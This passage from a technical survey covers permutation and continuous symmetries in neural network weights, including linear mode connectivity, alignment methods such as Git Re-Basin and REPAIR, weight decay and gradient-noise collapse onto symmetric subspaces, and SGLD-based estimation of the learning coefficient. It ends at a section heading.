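Ainsworth and colleagues give three methods for aligning network B with network A. One of them, activation matching, runs both networks on the same inputs and scores each pair of units, one from each network, by summing the products of their activations over those inputs. The best permutation of a layer maximises the total score of the matched pairs. This is a linear assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve exactly in polynomial time. Matching the highest-scoring pair first can give a lower total than the best permutation. Suppose A's first unit scores 9 and 8 with B's first and second units, and A's second unit scores 7 and 1. Matching the two first units leaves the two second units to be matched, for a total of 9 + 1 = 10, while the other assignment gives 8 + 7 = 15.

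Weight matching looks for the permutation that brings B's weights as close as possible to A's, without using the data. Reordering does not change the length of a weight vector, so this is the same as maximising the dot product of the two networks' weights. The layers cannot be matched separately, because reordering one layer's outputs also rearranges the columns of the next layer's weight matrix. If P_ℓ reorders the outputs of layer ℓ, B's weight matrix W_ℓ becomes P_ℓW_ℓP_(ℓ−1)ᵀ. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that choosing all the permutations together is NP-hard for networks with more than two weight matrices.

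However, choosing P_ℓ is again a linear assignment problem when all the other permutations are fixed. The score for a pair of units is the dot product of their incoming weights plus that of their outgoing weights, after applying the current permutations of the neighbouring layers. The algorithm visits the layers in random order, solves the assignment problem for each, and repeats until no permutation changes. It usually takes between seconds and a few minutes, but it may not find the best permutation.

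The third method trains the permutation to minimise the loss at the midpoint. At each step it finds the permuted copy of B closest to an unrestricted set of weights, computes the gradient of the midpoint loss with that copy, and uses it to update the unrestricted weights. This method gives the lowest barriers of the three but takes far more computation.

### Width and the limits of Git Re-Basin

All three methods removed the barrier between networks trained on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, weight matching removed it for ResNet-20, an image classifier, only when the network was 32 times its usual width. At the usual width, alignment did not linearly connect two trained copies of ResNet-20 or of VGG-16, another image classifier. On ImageNet, a much larger and harder dataset, alignment reduced the barrier by 67%.

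Ainsworth and colleagues also failed to connect networks early in training. They mention concurrent work by Benzing and co-authors, who found that a permutation computed at the end of training also connects the networks at initialization. The early failure may therefore be at least partly due to the search missing permutations that exist.

*Git Re-Basin* gives a hand-constructed example of good solutions that no permutation connects. The architecture alone therefore cannot guarantee connectivity, and any explanation of it has to involve training. This example is consistent with the conjecture, which concerns only the solutions that SGD finds.

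### Shrinking activations

Jordan and colleagues found that much of the barrier left after alignment comes from a loss of variance in the averaged network's activations, not from the order of the units. At the midpoint, the input to a first-layer unit is the average of the inputs to the two matched units. If these have equal variance and correlation ρ, their average has (1 + ρ)/2 times that variance. A typical correlation between aligned units is 0.4, so the variance falls by 30%. The calculation is not exact for later layers, but the loss of variance builds up with depth. When two aligned 35-layer networks were averaged, the last layers' activations were nearly the same for every input.

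Their correction, REPAIR, rescales and shifts each unit so that its mean and standard deviation equal the averages of those in the two original networks. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy at the midpoint from 66.0% to 94.1%, against 95.5% for the original networks. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, accuracy rose from below 1% to 56.5%, which still left a barrier of 20 percentage points. Doubling that network's width reduced the remaining barrier to 13 points.

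The type of normalisation matters for the same reason. Layer normalisation recomputes the scale of the activations for every input, which limits the shrinkage, whereas batch normalisation uses fixed statistics once training ends. With ResNet-20 at eight times the usual width, the aligned midpoint had an accuracy of 90.3% with layer normalisation and 32.3% with batch normalisation. REPAIR raised these to 93.2% and 94.4%. Jordan and colleagues point out that *Git Re-Basin* replaced batch normalisation with layer normalisation. They think this explains why it reported a zero barrier, while Singh and Jaggi, using a more flexible matching method on standard networks in 2020, still had a barrier of 16 points.

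These results support only a looser form of the conjecture, because REPAIR moves the averaged network off the straight line, as Jordan and colleagues acknowledge. A correlation of 0.4 also means the matched units are far from identical, so the two networks are not permuted copies of a single minimum.

### Networks without permutation symmetry

If permutations cause the barrier, networks without permutation symmetry should not need alignment. Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024) tested this with two designs in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*. The fixed-weight design holds some entries in each row of a weight matrix at random constants, in different positions for each row, so that no two units are interchangeable. The fixed-gate design multiplies each unit's input by a number between 0 and 1, which is computed from the inputs to all the units in the layer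 using a fixed random matrix. The table gives the barrier in test loss at the midpoint. The graph network classifies papers in a citation network.

| Network | Standard | Standard, aligned | Fixed gates | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.287 | 2.041 | 2.521 | 0.934 |
| ResNet, 8 times as wide | 2.640 | 0.509 | 1.492 | 0.031 |
| Graph network | 1.475 | 0.269 | 0.901 | 0.095 |

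The midpoint of two standard ResNets has a higher loss than a uniform guess over the ten CIFAR-10 classes, which gives about 2.3. Fixed weights gave the lowest barrier in every row, although the networks trained with them were often about as far apart in weight space as standard ones.

The fixed-gate results show that removing permutation symmetry is not enough to remove the barriers. Lim and colleagues prove that the fixed-gate activation has no such symmetry, yet networks that use it have higher barriers than aligned standard networks. The fixed-weight design works well only if its constants are much larger than ordinary initial weights, for example with a standard deviation of 1 instead of about 0.03. Both networks in a pair have the same constants, so they share a large part of their weights from the start. This could lower the barrier separately from any effect of removing the symmetry.

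*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why formally removing a symmetry may have little effect. If a layer's inputs lie in a low-dimensional subspace, units with different fixed weights can often compute the same functions on those inputs. Suppose x₂ = 0.1x₁ on all the data, and one unit can use only x₁ and another only x₂. Both can compute ReLU(x₁), but the first needs a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 10, so weight decay favours giving this role to the first unit in every run. If x₂ = x₁, both need a weight of 1, so the units are interchangeable on the data even though the architecture lacks the permutation symmetry, and the random initialization determines which unit takes the role.

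Bürgin and colleagues derive this cost for a general layer. Let the columns of U be an orthonormal basis of the input subspace, and let unit i have weights f + d ⊙ w, where f and d are fixed, w is trainable and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. On the data, the unit's function depends only on the projected weights a = Uᵀ(f + d ⊙ w). The smallest norm of w that produces a given a is

√((a − Uᵀf)ᵀ S⁺ (a − Uᵀf)), with S = Uᵀ Diag(d)² U,

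where S⁺ is the pseudoinverse of S. Different units find different functions cheap if their values of Uᵀf or S differ, so a design breaks the symmetry in practice only to the extent that these differences show up on the data.

### Very wide networks without alignment

The widths at which permutations work best raise another difficulty for the conjecture. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged very wide networks with and without weight matching. Before measuring the loss, they multiplied the logits by a constant fitted on part of the test set. The barriers at the midpoint were as follows.

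| Network | Width | Without permutation | With permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 16 times | 0.013 | −0.003 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 16 times | 0.056 | 0.155 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16 times | 0.066 | 0.177 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32 times | 0.087 | 0.173 |

The results varied considerably between runs, and weight matching gave a lower average barrier only on MNIST. The averaged networks remained accurate even with random permutations.

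Ito and colleagues explain this by how little the two networks interfere with each other. In the first layer, the midpoint network computes roughly half the sum of the two networks' activations, provided that ReLU acts almost additively on them. The next layer applies half the sum of the two weight matrices. If each network's matrix sends the other network's activations almost to zero, only (W_A z_A + W_B z_B)/4 remains. After L layers the output is

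(f_A + f_B)/2^L,

which is the average of the two networks' logits, divided by 2^(L−1). The division does not change the predicted class, but it makes the probabilities too even, which is why the loss needs the correction. In the widest networks, the midpoint's logits pointed in almost the same direction as this average. The effect depends on weight matrices of low rank and disappears when weaker weight decay lets the rank rise.

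The midpoint network therefore runs both original networks side by side, without any correspondence between their units. So a low barrier between very wide networks, at least after correcting the logits, is not evidence that the two networks learned the same units in a different order.

### Transformers and continuous symmetries

Permutations alone have not been enough to remove the loss barriers between trained transformers. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) adds an orthogonal map (a rotation or reflection) of the residual stream. The method first rewrites each normalisation layer so that it only divides by the vector's length, and moves the layer's centring and gains into the neighbouring weight matrices. One orthogonal map can then act on the whole stream without changing the network's function.

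Theus and colleagues compare attention heads by their query–key and value–output products. Changes of basis inside a head do not affect these products, so the method does not have to search over them. They match feed-forward units and heads by linear assignment. For the residual stream, they use the singular value decomposition to compute exactly the orthogonal map that brings B's weights closest to A's. "Learned matching" starts from this result and adjusts all the maps to minimise the task loss at points near the middle of the line.

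The experiments used six-layer vision transformers and a six-layer GPT-2-style language model trained on books. The permutation-only version of learned matching replaces the orthogonal map of the residual stream with a permutation.

| Alignment | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
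| Learned, permutations only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with orthogonal map | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The language model's remaining barrier of 0.41 still matters, because it multiplies the perplexity, a standard measure of how uncertain the model is about the next word piece, by about 1.5. Without alignment, the factor is about 77. Learned matching barely changed the permutations from weight matching and mainly refined the orthogonal map. At least in these small models, much of the barrier that remains after permutation comes from a continuous symmetry.

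### The objection that the search is too flexible

Alignment methods search an enormous set of maps. ResNet-50 has about 10^55,109 permutations, and an orthogonal map of a 256-dimensional residual stream has 32,640 continuous degrees of freedom. Such a search might find a low-loss line even between networks with little in common, particularly when it directly minimises the loss on that line.

This objection does not affect the claim that some suitable map exists. Every exact symmetry leaves the endpoints' functions unchanged, so a low-loss line is real however one finds it. Theus and colleagues also measured their barriers on test data. The objection is stronger against the claim that all solutions lie in one region, because a map fitted to one pair of networks may not fit a third. According to an earlier analysis by Ito and co-authors, which Theus and colleagues cite, permutations trained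 on the loss may overfit in this way, while those from weight matching carry over better from one pair to another.

Weight matching is the best available answer to the concern that permutations lower the barrier by fitting the line, because it uses neither the data nor the loss. In *Git Re-Basin* it performed almost as well as the trained permutations, and it reduced the CIFAR-10 transformers' barrier from 1.69 to 0.36. Fitting the line therefore cannot explain most of that reduction, though it may explain some of the rest.

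Ainsworth and colleagues concede that the conjecture is essentially impossible to disprove for realistically wide networks, because there are too many permutations to check them all and a failed search never rules out a better one. The evidence for it is strongest for wide image classifiers on small datasets, but Ito and colleagues' results make permutations look less necessary there. The conjecture remains unconfirmed at ordinary widths, and for transformers the evidence favours a broader version that includes rotations. Some barriers may have other causes. Juneja and co-authors found in 2022 that fine-tuned models are not always linearly connected, even though models fine-tuned from the same starting weights should already have their units in the same order.

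### What a low barrier says about the learning coefficient

Alignment experiments test how many separate low-loss regions remain when equivalent copies are counted as one. This number does not determine the dimension of any region or the learning coefficient λ. A barrier depends on the loss along one line, while λ depends on how fast the volume of low-loss weights shrinks as the loss tolerance falls. In the plane, the losses x² and x⁴ both have zero barrier between any two points on the y-axis, but λ is 1/2 for x² and 1/4 for x⁴. Conversely, every minimum of (ab − 1)² has λ = 1/2, but the barrier is 4.1 between some pairs of minima and almost zero between others.

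Linearly connected networks can compute different functions. Jordan and colleagues trained two networks on different parts of CIFAR-100, so that each was better on a different half of the classes. After alignment and REPAIR, many of the networks on the line between the two had a lower test loss than either.

Even two exact minima with no barrier between them can have different learning coefficients. The loss a⁴b² is zero all along the a-axis, but λ is 1/2 at (1, 0) and 1/4 at the origin.

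## How weight decay and gradient noise move weights towards symmetric configurations

The loss and the learning coefficient λ are constant along a symmetry orbit, so where training ends on the orbit depends on the starting weights and the training method. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the starting weights determine the position. Weight decay and the noise in SGD move the weights along the orbit, and can also drive them onto subspaces where units vanish or become identical, or where matrices lose rank.

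### Conserved quantities

In the two-weight network with loss (ab − y)², gradient flow changes a at rate −rb and b at rate −ra, where r = 2(ab − y). The rate of change of a² − b² is therefore −2rab + 2rab = 0, so a² − b² keeps its initial value c. Training ends where the curve a² − b² = c meets the curve ab = y. With y = 1 and starting weights (2, 0.1), c is 3.99 and training ends near (2.06, 0.49). The sharpness there is 2√(c² + 4), or about 8.9, compared with 4 at the balanced minimum (1, 1).

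The same argument works for any symmetry whose generator is X(w) = Aw with a symmetric matrix A. The quantity C(w) = wᵀAw changes at rate −2Aw·∇L, which is zero because the gradient is orthogonal to the generator. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) describes the resulting surfaces: a hyperbola for rescaling, a sphere for scaling all the weights together, and a hyperplane for a shift such as the softmax's. For a product W₂W₁, the whole matrix W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ stays constant.

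Conserved quantities do not correspond one to one with symmetry directions. With 64 hidden units, that matrix has 2,080 independent entries, while the group of changes of basis has dimension 4,096. The remaining directions are rotations, for which A is antisymmetric, so wᵀAw is always zero. Gradient flow can still conserve a different quantity when the loss has a rotational symmetry. For the loss (x² + y² − 1)², it moves straight towards or away from the origin, so the angle stays constant. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) calls the relationship more nuanced than earlier frameworks suggest. Those frameworks drew on Noether's theorem in physics, which derives a conserved quantity from each continuous symmetry.

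### Drift along the orbit

A step of finite size η follows the tangent to the curved surface C = constant, and so leaves it. If g is the gradient on the current batch of examples, then

C(w − ηg) = C(w) + η² gᵀAg.

In the two-weight network, each step therefore multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²r², which brings the weights closer to balance unless the steps are very large. The effect per step is of order η², so a² − b² is nearly constant when the step size is small, consistent with *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* (2022). If the network fits every example exactly, r goes to zero and the drift stops.

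With noisy labels, r does not go to zero on individual examples. If its mean square is 1 and η = 0.01, the imbalance a² − b² halves about every 6,900 steps. In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) prove that the imbalance decays exponentially in continuous time.

Gradient noise does not always lead to balance. For a symmetry that scales all the weights together, A is the identity matrix and C is the squared length of the weight vector. Each gradient step is perpendicular to this vector and therefore lengthens it, so without weight decay the length keeps growing.

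Weight decay adds γ|w|² to the loss. Near a minimum, averaging the formula above over batches of size S gives

dC/dt = −4γC + (η/S) Tr(ΣA),

where Σ is the covariance of the gradient over single examples. Up to a factor of two in the noise term, this is the equation that Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024) study in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They prove that each curve traced out by such a symmetry contains exactly one point where the right-hand side is zero, possibly at infinity, except in special cases where it is zero along the whole curve. The drift is always towards that point.

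Weight decay and gradient noise can favour different points. Suppose a linear unit has 100 uncorrelated inputs x of variance one, incoming weights b and a single outgoing weight a. The gradient is r(b·x) for a and rax for b, where r is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output a(b·x). If r is independent of x, the noise balances when |b|² = 100a², so |b| is ten times |a|. Weight decay alone would make |b| and |a| equal. In this example, the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues is about a fifth as large at the noise-balanced point, so noise leads to a flatter minimum than weight decay does.

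For other data, Ziyin and colleagues found that SGD ended at sharper minima, so noise along orbits does not support a general rule that SGD prefers flat minima. Their theory also offers an explanation for learning-rate warm-up. In a rank-one matrix factorisation, SGD diverged when started at a learning rate of 0.008, but it stayed stable at that rate after 5,000 steps at 0.001, during which noise moved the weights to a flatter region.

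### Adam

Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, divides each coordinate of a running average of the gradient by an estimate of that coordinate's typical size, so the update is no longer orthogonal to the orbit. In a simple model of Adam, every weight moves at the same speed in the direction that lowers the loss. The sizes of a and b then rise or fall together, so |a| − |b| stays constant instead of a² − b². From (2, 0.1), training ends near (2.33, 0.43) rather than (2.06, 0.49). *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) gives this law and reports no conserved quantity in numerical tests on larger matrix products or attention layers.

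Adam also depends on the choice of coordinate axes. If a network's loss has a rotation symmetry and its starting weights are rotated, gradient descent follows the rotated path, but Adam does so only if the rotation just reorders the coordinates or changes their signs. In *Dead Directions*, Shirodkar (2026) therefore excludes standard Adam from predictions about how training moves on the quotient, and constructs a variant whose updates respect the symmetry.

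### Subspaces that training cannot leave

Training can also move weights to points that a symmetry leaves fixed. Şimşek and colleagues showed that gradient flow never leaves the subspace where two units are identical. The same is true of the subspace fixed by any orthogonal matrix R that preserves the loss. Differentiating L(Rw) = L(w) gives Rᵀ∇L(Rw) = ∇L(w). If Rw = w, then R∇L(w) = ∇L(w), so the gradient lies in the subspace that R leaves fixed.

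When the weights lie in a symmetric subspace, the gradient on every batch also lies in that subspace, because the symmetry holds for every input. The weight decay term lies in it too, since it points along −w. No gradient step of any size can therefore take the weights out of the subspace. The conserved quantities above are different because their level sets are curved, so any finite step can leave them.

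R has to be orthogonal, or the gradient can point off the set of points that R fixes. For example, the non-orthogonal transformation (a, b) → (2b, a/2) preserves the product ab and fixes every point on the line a = 2b. But at (2, 1), the gradient of a loss that depends only on ab is proportional to (1, 2), which points off the line.

Chen and colleagues describe two families of these subspaces in ordinary networks. In the first, all of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights and its bias are zero. This subspace is invariant whenever the activation is zero at zero, as with tanh, ReLU and GELU. In the second, two units have the same incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. Equal incoming weights alone are not enough for invariance. A network with three hidden layers of 100 units has 300 subspaces of the first kind and 14,850 of the second.

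Zhao, Luo and Zhang (2025) ask whether symmetry accounts for every such set. In *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, they define a structural invariant manifold as a smooth surface in weight space that gradient flow never leaves, for any data and any analytic loss. They find these surfaces using the gradients of the network's output with respect to the weights at each possible input. The weights that can be reached from a starting point by following these gradients forwards and backwards, in any order, form a reachable set. Every structural invariant manifold is a union of reachable sets.

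A model that is linear in its weights typically has only one such manifold, the whole weight space. The network a₁e^(w₁x) + a₂e^(w₂x) also has a smaller one, the set where its two units are identical. Deeper networks have a hierarchy of these manifolds, and the lower-dimensional ones correspond to narrower networks. Zhao, Luo and Zhang prove that, for generic networks with one hidden layer, all structural invariant manifolds come from symmetries. The theorem requires a single output and an analytic, non-polynomial activation, so it does not cover ReLU. It also does not establish whether training approaches a given manifold.

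### Ziyin's mirror-symmetry theorem

Ziyin (2024), in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, shows that weight decay favours these subspaces. Let P be a projection, and suppose that the reflection I − 2P preserves the loss ℓ. It leaves fixed exactly the weights with Pw = 0. The theorem has four parts:

1. If Pw = 0, the gradient also satisfies P∇ℓ = 0.
2. At such weights the Hessian splits into two separate blocks, one for directions within the subspace and one for directions perpendicular to it.
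3. For any w with Pw ≠ 0, strong enough weight decay makes the penalised loss lower at the projected point (I − P)w than at w.
4. If the eigenvalues of the Hessian have a lower limit, there is a strength of weight decay above which every minimum satisfies Pw = 0.

The third part holds because projection reduces the penalty by γ|Pw|², which exceeds any change in the loss once γ is large enough. For the fourth, let s be the signed distance from the subspace along a perpendicular direction. Reflection reverses the sign of s, so the loss is an even function of s and has zero slope at s = 0. If no eigenvalue of the Hessian is below −κ, the loss can fall by at most ½κs² as s moves away from zero. The penalty rises by γs², so the fourth part holds when γ > κ/2.

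Many common symmetries include reflections, which gives the theorem's corollaries:

| Symmetry | Reflection | Weights that it leaves fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling of u and v by c and 1/c | c = −1 | u = v = 0 |
| Rotation of a matrix W | flip one direction n | nᵀW = 0, so W loses rank |
| Change of basis in a product W₂W₁ | flip n in both matrices | nᵀW₁ = 0 and W₂n = 0 |
| Exchange of two units | the exchange itself | the two units are identical |

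Rescaling symmetry therefore leads to sparse weights, rotation symmetry to low rank, and permutation symmetry to identical units. The identical units need not have zero weights. Ziyin gives the example (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + γ(w₁² + w₂²), whose only minimum for any positive γ is at w₁ = w₂ = 1/(2 + γ).

ReLU allows only positive factors c, so the first row does not apply to it directly. The assumption in the fourth part also fails for simple polynomial losses such as (ab − y)², whose Hessian has arbitrarily negative eigenvalues far from the origin. Ziyin notes, however, that the assumption holds within any bounded region, and direct calculation for this loss gives the same conclusion.

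### Weight decay as a threshold

Consider (ab − y)² + γ(a² + b²) with y positive. For a given product p = ab, the smallest possible value of a² + b² is 2|p|, at |a| = |b|. Choosing the best point on each orbit therefore turns the penalised loss into

(p − y)² + 2γ|p|.

This is the L1 penalty of the lasso, a standard method for sparse regression. Its minimum is at p = y − γ if y is greater than γ, and at p = 0 otherwise. A single weight θ behaves differently, since (θ − y)² + γθ² has its minimum at y/(1 + γ), which is never zero. With γ = 0.1:

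| Target y | One weight | Product of two weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.182 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 0 |

The calculation uses only positive rescaling, so it also applies to ReLU units. Ziyin derives a local version for every mirror symmetry. Because the loss is even in s, it depends smoothly on z = s², and the penalty γs² becomes the linear function γz. Ziyin also uses this to make chosen weights exactly zero by ordinary gradient descent. The method replaces each chosen weight with a product of two parameters and applies weight decay to both.

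Depth makes the effect stronger. For a product of three weights, every second derivative of (abc − y)² is zero at the origin, so any positive γ makes the origin a local minimum. Training that starts close enough to the origin will end there, whatever the value of y.

### Collapse through gradient noise

Gradient noise can have a similar effect without weight decay. Close to an invariant subspace, a gradient step multiplies the distance s from it by 1 − ηh, where h is the curvature of the batch's loss in the perpendicular direction. Suppose η = 0.1 and h is 2 or −2.2 with equal probability. The average curvature is −0.1, so the subspace is a ridge of the full loss, and gradient descent on the full data would multiply s by 1.01 per step. With random batches, each step multiplies s by either 0.8 or 1.22. Two steps, one of each kind, multiply it by 0.8 × 1.22 = 0.976, so over many steps the weights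 collapse onto the subspace.

After 1,000 steps, the typical distance is about five millionths of its starting value. The average distance over many runs nevertheless grows by a factor of 1.01 per step in this linear approximation, because a few runs move very far away. What matters for a typical run is the average of log|1 − ηh|, which Ziyin gives as the condition for collapse when it is negative. In the example it is negative for learning rates between about 0.045 and 0.70. For small η the condition is approximately

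η > −2 E[h]/E[h²],

so noisier curvature lowers the learning rate needed. Weight decay adds 2γ to every h and makes collapse easier still.

Chen and colleagues derive the corresponding condition in continuous time, where the noise depends on η divided by the batch size. Their condition is necessary and sufficient in one dimension, apart from the borderline case, but in higher dimensions they have only a sufficient condition, because the subspace may attract the weights from some directions and repel them from others.

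Label noise gives a simple case. Let the loss be ½(ab − y − ξ)², where ξ is fresh noise with mean zero and variance ζ² at each step. Near the origin, a step multiplies a + b by 1 + η(y + ξ) and a − b by 1 − η(y + ξ). For small steps and small positive y, the averages of the logarithms are about ηy − ½η²ζ² and −ηy − ½η²ζ². The second is always negative, and the first is negative when

y < ηζ²/2.

Below this threshold both weights collapse to zero. Above it, the average of the product settles at y − ηζ²/2 in the continuous-time model of Chen and colleagues. Because this loss has a factor of ½, weight decay lowers the product by 2γ instead of γ. Noise therefore has the same effect on the average as weight decay with γ = ηζ²/4.

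They use this result to analyse a linear network that learns from a noisy low-rank teacher. Each singular value of the data has its own threshold, so the network never learns the weakest ones, which are mostly noise. In their simulation, the teacher had 64 inputs, 64 outputs and rank 8, and the network trained on 1,024 examples. It trained for 50,000 steps at a high learning rate, then for 10,000 steps at a tenth of that rate. More gradient noise in the first phase led to a lower test error at the end of training. The analysis assumes that the noise acts on each singular value separately. With unstructured noise, the singular values also repel one another, which counteracts the loss of rank.

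### Evidence from trained networks

Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in two image classifiers, VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. They replaced ReLU with GELU because ReLU networks may have larger invariant sets. They counted a unit as vanished if its incoming and outgoing weights were below 10% of the largest norm in its layer. They counted two units as identical if the normalised squared distance between their weights was below 0.1, compared with about 2 for unrelated units.

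Some layers contained large groups of nearly identical units after 100,000 steps for VGG-16 and a million for ResNet-18. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent units. In VGG-16, the proportion of independent units fell sharply from the seventh to the eighth convolutional layer, where the width doubles from 256 to 512 channels. Much of the added width was therefore redundant. Changing the batch size had no simple effect, although the theory predicts that smaller batches act like higher learning rates.

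The learning-rate experiment does not isolate gradient noise, because every run also used weight decay of 0.0005 and momentum of 0.9. With the usual form of momentum, a unit that receives no gradient shrinks by a factor of e⁵⁰ over 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, but only by e⁵, about 150, at 0.01. Weight decay alone could therefore produce more vanished units at higher learning rates. A second experiment avoids this problem by keeping the learning rate fixed for a million steps and giving a fraction of the examples in each batch wrong labels. More label noise left fewer independent units, but wrong labels also weaken the signal that keeps units apart, so this experiment does not isolate the noise term either.

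Ziyin's experiments vary the two causes separately. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the units of the last hidden layer formed blocks with highly correlated activations when training used weight decay, but rarely without it. In smaller models, gradient noise was enough to cause collapse. A matrix factorisation of dimension 200 reached lower-rank solutions as the noise increased, but stayed at full rank when a residual connection removed the rotation symmetry. The evidence therefore favours weight decay as a cause of collapse in standard image classifiers and noise in small models.

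### Benefits, lost capacity and remedies

Collapse helps when it removes parts of the network that would otherwise have fitted noise. It may also explain why training for a long time at a high learning rate improves the final result even after the loss has stopped falling. Chen and colleagues trained both classifiers at a learning rate of 0.1 and lowered it to 0.01 after 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 steps. The training loss and test accuracy had already levelled off by step 10,000, but lowering the rate later gave higher final accuracy and fewer independent units.

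The example with curvatures 2 and −2.2 shows how this could work. At a learning rate of 0.01, the two factors are 0.98 and 1.022, and their product is slightly above 1, so the weights now move away from the subspace. It would take about 15,600 steps at this rate to undo the collapse from 1,000 steps at the high rate. Directions with a weak signal may therefore stay collapsed until training ends.

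The same slowness is a disadvantage if the task changes. Networks that train on a sequence of tasks often become worse at learning new ones, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Ziyin attributes this to collapse, because a network inside an invariant subspace can only lose capacity. The weights only approach the subspace, so they could still escape, although rounding can make two units exactly equal. In a test with linear regression on successive tasks, a model with an added rescaling symmetry lost plasticity and a plain one did not.

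Ziyin proposes two remedies. One adds noise that does not vanish on the subspace to the gradient, so that it keeps pushing the weights out. The other adds a small fixed random number βᵢ to each weight wᵢ. Weight decay then pulls the effective weights w + β towards β instead of zero, and a random β lies outside the symmetric subspaces. Without weight decay, gradient descent would take the effective weights along the same path as before, because adding β only shifts the coordinates.

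*Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization* (2024) compares a symmetry-removal method called syre with dropout, weight decay and W-fix, which holds some weights constant. The comparison uses the loss (wᵀw)² − wᵀBw with 1,000 weights, where B is a fixed symmetric matrix. Reflecting w along any eigenvector of B leaves this loss unchanged. If B has a single largest eigenvalue and it is positive, each minimum lies along that eigenvector, and 999 of the 1,000 reflections leave it fixed. Reducing the loss therefore conflicts with reducing symmetry. Only syre moved smoothly between solutions with little symmetry and solutions with the lowest loss.

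### Why this is not the Bayesian preference for low λ

Symmetric configurations often have a low learning coefficient, because at an exact fit the loss grows no faster than s⁴ with the distance s from the invariant subspace. SGD and a Bayesian learner can therefore reach similar solutions, such as networks with dead or duplicate units, but for different reasons.

In the label-noise example, SGD and a Bayesian learner can reach different solutions. Suppose the noise has variance 1, the learning rate is 0.1 and the target product is y = 0.04. The threshold ηζ²/2 is then 0.05, so SGD with one example per step sets both weights to zero, however many examples it trains on. For a Bayesian learner, a product of zero raises the nLₙ term of the free energy by about ny²/2, which is 80 at n = 100,000. The complexity terms are too small to offset this, because λ is 1/2 both at the origin and at the correct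 product, and the multiplicity of 2 at the origin lowers the free energy by only log log n, about 2.4. The Bayesian learner therefore keeps the product. SGD would also keep it at a learning rate below 0.08, whereas the posterior distribution does not depend on the learning rate.

The learning coefficient λ is constant along an orbit, so a preference for low λ cannot explain the drift towards noise-balanced weights. With a uniform prior over a bounded region, the posterior for the two-weight network spreads over the whole low-loss curve. A Gaussian prior favours balanced weights, but this preference does not strengthen as the sample size n grows.

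The difference arises because the noise in SGD depends on the weights. If the noise had the same strength everywhere and in every direction, training would be a simple diffusion with a stationary density proportional to exp(−L/T), where the temperature T measures the strength of the noise. With T = 1/n and a uniform prior, this is the Bayesian posterior. But at points on an invariant subspace, SGD noise has no component perpendicular to the subspace, so the weights can get stuck there, even at a maximum of the loss. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2023) likewise finds that SGD differs most from simple diffusion when the loss has symmetries.

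## Estimating the learning coefficient when the weights have symmetries

Nobody can directly measure the low-loss volume of a large network, so the standard estimator of the learning coefficient λ uses the average loss of weights sampled around a checkpoint (a saved set of weights). This average depends on how fast the low-loss volume shrinks. The estimate depends on several sampling settings and, unlike λ itself, can change when a symmetry moves the weights.

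### From average loss to λ

Suppose one samples weights near a minimum w* with density proportional to exp(−tK(w)), where K is the excess loss and t is large. By the volume law, the integral of this expression is about C t^(−λ) (log t)^(m−1). The derivative of its negative logarithm with respect to t is the average of K, so

t · E[K] ≈ λ − (m − 1)/log t.

The estimator of Lau and colleagues is

λ̂ = nβ (E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w*)),

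where the average is over weights with density proportional to

exp(−nβLₙ(w) − ½γ|w − w*|²).

The product nβ replaces t. The inverse temperature β gives the data less weight than in an ordinary posterior, which has β = 1. The second term replaces the small ball in the definition of the local learning coefficient, and the penalty strength γ sets how strongly it keeps the samples near w*.

Lau and colleagues set β = 1/log n, following a 2013 result by Watanabe. The average of nLₙ exceeds nLₙ(w*) by about λ/β, which at this β is λ log n, the complexity term of the free energy. For n = 50,000, β is about 0.092 and nβ is about 4,600. The finite data set adds a random error of order √(λ/(2 log n)) to the estimate. With a million examples, this error is about 0.3% of λ if λ is 5,000 and about 19% if λ is 1.

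To draw the samples, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is SGD with added noise. The chain starts at w*, and each step changes the weights by

−(ε/2) [nβ∇L_B(w) + γ(w − w*)] + Gaussian noise of variance ε,

where L_B is the loss on a small batch of examples and ε is the step size. One discards the early steps, averages the batch losses over the rest, and subtracts the loss at w*.

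| Setting | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|
| Step size ε | The chain has not spread out, so the estimate is too low | Numerical error makes the estimate too high, or the chain diverges |
| Number of steps | The estimate is too low | Only wastes computation |
| Penalty strength γ | The chain may wander off to weights with a lower loss, which can make the estimate negative | The penalty drowns out the loss, and the estimate is too low |

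To tune the step size, Lau and colleagues compute how often an exact sampler would accept each step, and aim for 90–95%. (Their guide recommends larger steps when acceptance is too low, which must be a slip, since larger steps increase the numerical error.) They also advise running the chain until the loss levels off, because the estimate can be far too low if the loss is still rising, even slowly.

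### What the estimator counts

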